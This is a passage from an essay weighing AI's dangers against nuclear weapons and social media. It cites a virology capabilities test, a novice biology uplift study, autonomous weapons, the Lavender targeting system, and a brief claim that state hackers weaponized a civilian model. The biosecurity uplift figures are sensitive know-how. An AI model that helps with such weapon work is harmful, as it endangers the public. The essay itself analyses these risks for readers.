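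AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that AI won't start a nuclear war anytime soon but is making people more likely to start one. If so, some of the risk of nuclear war comes from AI, and comparing AI and nuclear weapons as separate dangers understates the danger from AI.

### Help with biological weapons

AI models can answer many difficult questions about viruses. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, expert virologists correctly answered an average of 22% of questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. But laboratory work is harder than answering questions, because it requires equipment, materials and practical skill.

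*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this difference directly by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups tried a series of tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core series, compared with almost 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a typical single task, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times.

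This is fairly reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about today's much stronger models, or about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might need help only with the hardest steps. There seems to be no public case of anyone killing people with a biological weapon made with AI's help. However, one success could cause a disaster, because a disease can keep spreading after the attacker has stopped.

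### The three claims applied to AI

The second premise of the original argument contained three claims about social media: it cannot itself kill, it cannot kill quickly, and nobody will turn it into a weapon. Only the first claim still holds for AI, and only for some kinds of AI.

A chatbot that only produces text can't itself kill, in the same narrow sense that a social media post can't, but AI in a weapon can. Once somebody launches a drone that finds and attacks its own target, nobody has to make another decision before the victim dies. Even if the explosive does the killing, it would not have reached that person without the software.

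AI agents fall between social media and nuclear weapons. If an agent disables a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the harm is indirect, because it comes through a damaged system. But an attacker needs far less help with an AI agent than with social media. Someone who sends an agent to attack a network may not have to persuade anybody, whereas RTLM needed thousands of listeners to act on its broadcasts, and any of them could have refused.

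AI can kill quickly when used for military targeting, if the officers' accounts of Lavender are even roughly right. An officer could approve a target in seconds, and an aircraft could attack soon afterwards. State-backed hackers have also already turned a civilian model into a weapon by adapting it for attacks.

No single use of AI has yet killed anywhere near as many people as the bomb did at Hiroshima. But the limits on what AI can do are changing much faster than the limits on what a social media post can do.
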